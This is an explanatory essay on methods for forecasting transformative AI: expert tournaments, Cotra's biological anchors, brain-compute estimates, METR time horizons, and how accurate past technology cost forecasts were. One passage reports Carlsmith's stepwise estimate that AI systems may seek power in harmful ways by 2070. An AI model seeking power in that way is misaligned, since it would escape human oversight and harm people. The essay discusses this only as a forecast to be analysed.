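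The groups roughly agreed about when powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They were also fairly close on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Karger thinks their dispute is largely about how soon AI will become dangerous and about more general beliefs, such as how well societies respond to threats, neither of which better forecasts of AI's abilities would settle.

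A less flattering explanation, suggested by Karger and colleagues, is that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when there's little risk of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Both findings fit this explanation but don't prove it, since someone who honestly expects AI to be safe until 2050 and dangerous afterwards would make similar forecasts. That expectation doesn't explain the overestimate as easily, and neuroscientists made a similar mistake about their colleagues' views on preserved memories.

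Participants agreed where they had historical data. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the superforecasters don't give lower numbers for everything. Similarly, discussion will probably bring people closer on the brain's firing rates, but much less so on how much biological detail matters for estimating its computing power. If two camps remain after a long discussion, organisers should report both estimates and avoid extremizing the pooled answer, since the experts have already shared their evidence.

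The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later analysis of the tournament, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so forecasters' short-run accuracy doesn't show which camp to believe either.

### One analyst or a panel

An organisation can ask one person to read the evidence, interview experts and reach a judgement, instead of convening a panel. Carlsmith did this to estimate the brain's computing power. An analyst can follow an argument across several fields, notice when two experts are relying on the same study, and ignore a claim that turns out to be wrong, whereas a formula would average it in with the rest.

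An analyst's reasoning can also be easier to check. Carlsmith later estimated the risk of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways by 2070, and Hadshar lists his steps. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65% that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that did great damage. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all four is their product, about 14%. A reader who thinks the 40% should be 20% can halve the result. A panel's median has no such steps to change, and the tournament's five million words of explanation are more than most readers could check.

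But one person's biases can affect every step. If Carlsmith's four estimates were each ten percentage points too low, the right answer would be 25%, nearly twice his. In a panel, some of those biases would cancel out. An analyst also decides whom to interview and how much to trust each of them, and nobody can rerun those decisions to check whether they would be the same. A panel's organisers choose the experts too, but they can publish every answer so that others can recalculate the result with different weights.

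Single analysts' estimates can vary enormously. Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI with estimates by individuals, which range from 0.0005% to Toby Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. The tournament's two medians differ by only a factor of eight. The comparison is unfair, because Ord was estimating a broader kind of catastrophe and medians vary less than individual answers. Still, it shows how much an estimate can depend on which analyst an organisation hires.

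Splitting an estimate into factors and consulting a panel of experts work better together than separately. To estimate the brain's computing power, an analyst could split the calculation into synapses, spikes per second and FLOP per spike, as Carlsmith did, and a panel could estimate each factor using the IDEA protocol. If the organisers published each expert's answers from before and after the discussion, readers could see which factor the experts disagreed about and whether the discussion had helped.

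## How a brain estimate becomes a date

Turning a brain compute estimate into a date requires further assumptions, such as about training, prices and budgets. Moravec and Kurzweil left out training and estimated when an affordable computer would match the brain's computing power. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built her forecast around training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was about 2050.

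### From 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to the 2040s

Cotra centred her distribution for the brain's computing power on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's median. She judged that engineers' designs in 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she centred her estimate for a transformative model on ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. She allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way in how the model would compare with the brain.

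Cotra next estimated the model's number of parameters, the values set during training. She divided the model's speed by about 30, the ratio of speed to parameters in typical neural networks. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

How much training the model needs depends on its parameters and on its effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but it could take months to find out whether a model has become better at learning a profession. Cotra's formula is:

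training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, and in one of her own calculations Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. (FLOP without "/s" is a total number of operations, not a speed.) With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the result is:

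1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra combined whole distributions instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for horizons of about this length. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, that much training would have cost $300 quadrillion.

In Cotra's model, three trends make the required computation affordable. According to a guide to the model by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumes that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

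A simplified calculation shows where the date comes from. One per cent of US GDP in 2020 was about $200 billion, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The model needs 1.5 million times as much. If the price of computation and the amount needed both halve every 2.5 years, the share of the requirement that a fixed budget covers grows 1.74 times each year and reaches 100% after 26 years, in 2046. Spending would reach the $200 billion limit by then even if it started from $140 million in 2025.

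### Six anchors and one person's weights

The right horizon length is unknown, and a comparison with biology could also be based on childhood or evolution. Cotra therefore made six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What determines the training computation | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
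| Neural network, short horizon | The formula above, with 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The same formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
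| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

To estimate the computation done over evolution, she multiplied 10²¹ animals alive at any time by 10,000 FLOP/s each, her guess for a nematode worm, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. She also cut off the low end of every distribution, reasoning that if the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have one. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon anchor.

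Cotra combined the anchors by taking a weighted average of their forecasts. This is a linear pool, a method also used to combine experts' forecasts, applied here to rival theories. According to Epoch AI, the result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra chose the weights by informally combining other people's opinions with her own. Her report grew out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, though she says the conclusions are her own. She gave the short-horizon anchor 20% partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation needed for training. Readers can't see how many researchers disagreed or how much each opinion counted.

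She put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or one that needs less compute would work at 80%, but she could see how someone else might say a third. If we scale down the weights on those anchors so that they total a third, the chance of transformative AI before 2030 falls from 8% to about 3%. The median date depends less on the exact weights. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast.

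### How many years an order of magnitude is worth

If usable computation grows by a factor of g each year, from more hardware and better algorithms together, an error of one order of magnitude in the amount needed moves the date by:

1 / log₁₀(g) years

With a doubling every two years, the annual growth factor g is 1.41, and Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s translates into a range of dates about 27 years wide, compared with four years if growth is tenfold a year.

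These figures apply to a forecast like Moravec's, in which the hardware only has to match the brain. In Cotra's neural network anchors, a higher brain estimate raises the computation needed for training in two ways. If the estimate is ten times as high, each second of training takes ten times as many FLOP. The model also has ten times as many parameters, which require 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many examples. Training therefore takes 63 times as much computation, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more, so Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain becomes a range of 7.2 orders for training.

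| Yearly growth in usable computation | Years per order of magnitude | Carlsmith's range, hardware only | Carlsmith's range, neural network anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 6.6 | 27 years | 48 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 6.8-fold | 1.2 | 5 years | 9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 4 years | 7 years |

The last column covers anchors that carry only 65% of the weight in Cotra's forecast. In the lifetime and genome anchors, a tenfold higher brain estimate increases the compute needed for training only tenfold.

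Recent growth has been near the bottom of the table. Alexander takes his figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. The computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made training 3.0 times as efficient each year. Multiplied together before rounding, these rates give 10.7-fold growth a year, so an order of magnitude now takes 0.97 years.

The algorithmic part of this growth is hard to measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model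 learns from a large body of text. Leading developers have probably gained more, but even with a gain of 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.0-fold, usable computation grows 6.8-fold a year.

At today's pace of growth, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range would take between four and nine years to cross. But companies can't indefinitely increase their spending much faster than the economy grows, so growth may have slowed by the time developers reach the higher brain estimates. The high end of the range could therefore add many more years than the formula gives.

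### Whether the brain is the right place to start

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, a dispute that Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky thought the amount of computation in a brain doesn't constrain how engineers reach AI. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that he thought a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could by 1920. He also thought AI would probably arrive before Cotra's date, because researchers would look hard for a quicker route.

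This is a good objection to treating the anchors as the minimum compute needed, and a brain compute estimate isn't a minimum for the same reason. The objection is weaker if we treat the anchors as an amount that would probably be enough. Epoch AI calls training one huge model an "unusually brute-force approach" and suggests treating the date for that approach as a soft upper bound on the date by any route. A quicker route is then compatible with the model, but the model's median is too late as a forecast of when AI will arrive.

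Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the model on his blog Cold Takes by pointing to conclusions that need fewer assumptions. He expected AI models comparable in size to the brain within a decade or so. If computation kept getting cheaper at the rates Cotra estimated, even the amounts required by her most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century. His reply supports taking seriously the possibility of transformative AI before 2100, but it does little to support a date of 2050 over 2035 or 2080.

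Each side has been partly right so far. In February 2026, Alexander saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted, and progress had mostly come from scaling up existing methods, as Cotra expected. But it had come much faster than she expected, so Yudkowsky looked right that her forecast was too late.

Other critics doubted that anyone could know how much training a brain-sized model needs. Cotra agreed that this was her biggest uncertainty. She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible. The medians of her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, a wider gap than Carlsmith's whole range for the brain. Even an exact estimate of the brain's computing power would leave most of this uncertainty in place.

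The model also leaves out the supply of data. In the example above, 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples of 8.8 hours each add up to about 650 billion years of experience. Cotra estimates that the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take a person about 3,000 years to read. People could never supply that much experience, so it would have to come from simulations that run much faster than real time. Memory is a smaller obstacle. At two bytes each, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters take up 600 terabytes, which a developer could spread over many chips if data could move between them fast enough.

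Cotra's main reply on data was that developers could find ways to shorten the horizon. They could have people reward behaviour that tends to turn out well, instead of waiting for the outcome, or train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes. Still, she estimated when the computation would be affordable, not when the data would exist. Epoch AI reports that she thought her forecasting model overstated the chance of early arrival, because unforeseen bottlenecks could cause delays, and understated the chance of later arrival, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

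### The input that Cotra studied least

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten counted about five changes behind the move, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, and argued that a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date from the start. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

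Most of that last change came from algorithms. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match the best image classifier of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a transformative model than to improve results on a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". According to Alexander, she ended up assuming algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. He thinks her estimate was too low because the benchmark was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements.

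GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Closing that gap takes 21 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected, and 11 years at 10.7-fold growth. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would have moved the date by only about two years at the slower rate. Open Philanthropy had a full report on the brain, with dozens of expert interviews, but the input that caused the largest error came largely from one paper about image classifiers.

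The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to spotting this early on. He argued that the results of Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that little work had gone into the forecast of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model treated growth rates as single values, which made its range of dates too narrow. If Cotra had given the rate of algorithmic progress a distribution as wide as the one she gave the brain's computing power, her estimate of the chance of AI before 2030 would have been higher than 8%.

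The revised date of 2030 could still be wrong, even though it fits current opinion better than 2052 does. Crox corrected the inputs whose true values people could look up, but the anchors and their weights are still guesses.

### Comparing the anchors with today's models

Anthropic has published evidence on how much computation leading models take. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new capability records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that many used considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises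 tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so we have to convert 10²⁶ into 2020 terms before comparing it with them. The converted figure depends on how fast algorithms have improved since 2020.

| Yearly algorithmic gain since 2020 | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms | Times short of the short-horizon median | Times short of the medium-horizon median |
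|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 | 60 million |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2,000 | 7 million |
| 3.0-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 7 × 10²⁸ | 140 | 400,000 |

No AI has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but this doesn't refute the neural network, genome or evolution anchors, because their medians are all well above the compute today's models used. If the bottom row is right, developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP without producing a transformative model, which is mild evidence against that anchor. If progress stalled now and resumed at 10³¹ FLOP, that would be good evidence for the short-horizon anchor, but nobody has tested this.

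The figure is more informative about Cotra's method than about her anchors. Growth from about 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2026 is 3.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's 3.6, so the computation part of her forecast has been reasonably accurate. But training computation has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these, so capabilities can improve without the large increases in pretraining that a forecasting model like Cotra's relies on.

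A better test of the brain estimate itself is how much computation a model uses while it works. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models, an earlier series of large Claude models, use about 450 billion parameters for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes in one step. At two operations per parameter and four tokens per subjective second, that's about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, which is 250 times less than Cotra's central estimate for the brain and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

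If Nesov is roughly right, much of the work people do with their brains needs far less computation than the brain estimates suggest. That's compatible with Carlsmith's estimates of how much computation would be enough. But we can't conclude that a brain's full abilities need only 10¹² FLOP/s, because these models can't do everything a person can, and they often write long chains of reasoning about problems that people solve in a few steps. The parameter count is also an outsider's guess.

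### Task length in place of the brain

Some newer forecasts don't use a brain estimate. The AI Futures Project starts from the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A forecaster can then estimate what time horizon AI needs to reach a milestone and how fast the time horizon is doubling.

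The project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* how two of them changed their forecasts in the three months to April 2026.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
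| Doubling time of the time horizon, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Time horizon needed at 80% success, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median date for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Median date for the Automated Coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

A rough calculation shows how much each input changes the date. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best public models complete tasks of a little over an hour with 80% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 11 doublings from one hour. At four months per doubling, reaching it takes 44 months, from April 2026 to the end of 2029. At 5.5 months per doubling, it takes 16 months longer. Requiring three years instead of one adds only about six months at the four-month pace. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than this calculation's result, partly because the full model also includes the help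 AI developers get from AI.

The required time horizon now has the role that the brain estimate had in Cotra's model. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by 1.1 years, about as much as a tenfold change in required computation does at today's growth rate. The requirement is also just as much a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo cut it to a third because he was impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. He couldn't have checked by measurement whether a one-year requirement was right, since nobody has seen an AI replace a company's engineers.

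The doubling time also depends on judgement, because forecasters have to decide which models to include and whether the trend will hold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Forecasters have to judge whether that was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. METR is also running out of hard enough tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. Beyond that length, forecasters have to extend the trend without measurements until METR builds longer tasks.

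METR's time horizon is also easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon. METR's is the length of the tasks a trained model can finish, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed for feedback in training. Alexander conflates the two when he argues that Cotra's shortest horizons can't be right because AI has already passed the point where it can do tasks that take people seconds. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, can now finish tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports her suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, and therefore supports the anchors that need less training compute.

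Kokotajlo and his colleagues also give a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect AI to automate AI research even sooner than the group itself does. These are direct opinions like those collected in surveys, and they raise the same doubts about who is answering. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and the same test results, but their medians are two years apart, entirely because they judge the inputs differently.

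## How accurate expert forecasts of other technologies have been

All forecasts of AI rely on some judgements that nobody can check yet, but we can compare older forecasts of other technologies with what happened. Experts have predicted the cost of wind power and batteries, and in the 1960s futurists listed the inventions they expected by 2000. These forecasters were usually overconfident, and in energy they mostly underestimated progress.

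### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen. Few people are, though superforecasters and bridge players are, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025). In laboratory studies, untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions were right only 70% to 80% of the time, according to a review cited by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

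Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how any coin will land. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecast of 70% scores:

If the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

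If it doesn't: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (The original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If the chance really is 70%, saying so scores 0.21 on average, while saying 90% scores 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

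For quantities such as costs, we can count how often the truth falls inside an expert's range, as Cooke does with seed questions.

### Wind power from 2014 to 2019

The best-documented forecasting error in energy comes from a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported median forecasts that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. The experts put the chance of a fall of more than 40% at about 10%.

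Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared earlier expert forecasts with estimates of the average cost of electricity over a wind farm's life. From 2014 to 2019, this cost fell by 28% to 36% on land and by 28% to 49% at sea. The vast majority of the experts had expected a slower fall even in their low-cost scenario, and had seen only a 10% chance that costs would be lower than in that scenario.

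This is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because they were all forecasting the same two costs, and the same events affected both. If they had all shared one well-calibrated view, costs would still have fallen below everyone's low-cost scenario one time in ten. The survey is stronger evidence when combined with several earlier surveys on solar power, in which experts also underestimated how fast costs would fall.

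The organisers told the experts to ignore interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, and both then fell. This explains some of the error, but Wiser and colleagues estimate that correcting for it would narrow the gap for onshore wind by only about 5% of the cost. They think the experts may have underestimated how much auctions would force developers to compete on price.

Turbines also grew faster than the experts predicted. Offshore turbines in Europe had an average capacity of 3.4 megawatts in 2014, and the experts expected 11 by 2030. By 2019 the average was already 7, so 47% of the expected growth had taken place in 31% of the time. The experts had correctly named larger turbines as the most important source of savings.

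Extrapolating from past data would have done no better on land. Forecasters often use Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

At a learning rate of 20%, three doublings of cumulative capacity reduce the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting level. The long-term learning rate for onshore wind was 10% to 20%, but from 2014 to 2019 it was 35% to 46%. Offshore wind costs had been rising since 2000, so extrapolating from them would probably have given a forecast of further increases. The experts correctly expected a fall, because they foresaw changes that weren't yet in the data.

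For offshore wind, the experts whom the organisers had singled out in advance as leaders in the field tended to be more accurate. For onshore wind, those who knew about whole wind farms, rather than single components, and about several regions tended to do better. Wiser and colleagues also found that the more accurate experts had been more optimistic and had given wider ranges. This is weak evidence of insight, because when costs fall faster than almost anyone expected, optimists will be more accurate even if they were only lucky.

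In 2020 the team surveyed 140 experts, who started from the new, lower costs but predicted roughly the same percentage falls as before. Their forecasts for onshore wind imply a learning rate of about 13%, which would make the faster fall in costs over the previous five years an exception. They may be right, but if the faster pace continues, they will have underestimated the decline again.

### Experts against simple models

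*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader test. It compares experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those from four simple models, some based on Wright's law and others on Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Each model used only data that would have been available at the time of its forecast. The paper then checks both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

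The models' ranges between the 5th and 95th percentiles contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by CMCC, a climate research centre involved in it. But both methods underestimated progress, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

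The models did better partly because their ranges tend to be wider, as they were in the new forecasts Meng and colleagues made for 2030. A wide enough range will contain the true value, but the models' medians were also closer to it, so width isn't the whole explanation. The test was also small. It covered at most ten years, and the six technologies' results aren't independent because the same policies and markets affected them all. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are generally better than experts.

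Expert forecasts of battery prices erred in the same direction. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* draws on a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together put the price at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. The article recommends learning curves instead, and reports that a 28% fall in cost per doubling fits past prices almost perfectly. This comparison is unfair to the experts, who had to predict prices that were already known when the curve was fitted.

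Social pressure may explain some of the experts' caution. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a technology's cost will fall 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

Forecasters have sometimes been too optimistic, as they were about nuclear power and about burning biomass and capturing the carbon. The studies of costs also have a selection effect. Researchers can compare a forecast with a market price only if the technology reached the market, so the studies may leave out technologies that experts expected to succeed but that failed.

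Experts may do better when asked to rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be customised for each project. The researchers then used past data to convert those ratings into learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The results are encouraging, but the researchers tested the method on technologies whose costs were already known.

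### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

Most forecasts of new inventions are not based on data about how costs have changed over time. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, futurists at the Hudson Institute, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright asked a panel to judge these forecasts for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

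The eight panel members rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning that the predicted development hadn't happened yet but might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. Forecasts of business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home were among the best rated, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

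How well calibrated these forecasts were depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would "probably agree" with 90% to 95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant a probability below 90%. He notes that they suggested even odds, give or take a factor of five, for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have had a higher probability than that.

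If they gave every item on the main list 92%, their Brier score was:

0.45 × (0.92 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.92 − 0)² = 0.47

They would have scored 0.25 by giving each item 50%.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. This is weaker evidence for the accuracy of AI forecasts than it may seem, because every forecast on the list was that something would happen, so the list was bound to do well wherever technology advanced quickly. Many of the correct forecasts also required existing machines to get cheaper and spread, which is different from inventing a machine that can do any job.

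While Albright studied one book by two people, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of forecasts from many sources. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts with shorter time horizons were more accurate, as were those made with quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend.

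Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Of all the methods, asking experts produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so these results, unlike those of the energy studies, give no reason to shift a forecast date in either direction.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

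Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study from Carie Mullins, who had worked on the 2013 one, to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to check at least 400 of them. Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the result and objected that Mullins had treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. This doesn't suit forecasts of a level, such as one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

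Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains that other records are also hard to learn from because many forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Another from the same year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might include a chess computer, or a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else. Albright's panel had the same problem, and disagreed most about loosely worded items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

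Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Whether it was correct depends on how each city's boundaries are drawn, and the study found no figures for that exact year.

Most old forecasts also came without probabilities. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that's a good result if they were 50% sure of each one, but a bad result if they were 90% sure. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since anyone can correctly predict that the world's population will stay above five billion. To measure skill, researchers need to compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a straight-line extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time, and they rarely have one. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses and found that the long-term forecasts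 did worse, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of a random guess convincing.

In most arguments about long-range forecasting, people pick examples that support their view, either forecasts that look brilliant in hindsight or embarrassing ones. The 1967 list of 100 forecasts is more useful than a collection of famous predictions because Albright scored every item on it. But scoring only the precise forecasts in an old report is also selective, since people may be more precise about things that are easier to predict, such as population.

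### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself before anyone knew the answers. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. One question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. With three possible answers, a random guess has a one in three chance of being right, so he had a baseline for every question.

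The experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than simple extrapolation. The experts were overconfident, and specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, especially on longer-term forecasts.

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The book's "long-term" forecasts mostly covered three to five years, so they can't show much about longer periods, although many people take Tetlock's remark to mean that forecasts beyond five years are worthless. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of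 nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy over decades therefore seems to depend on the subject.

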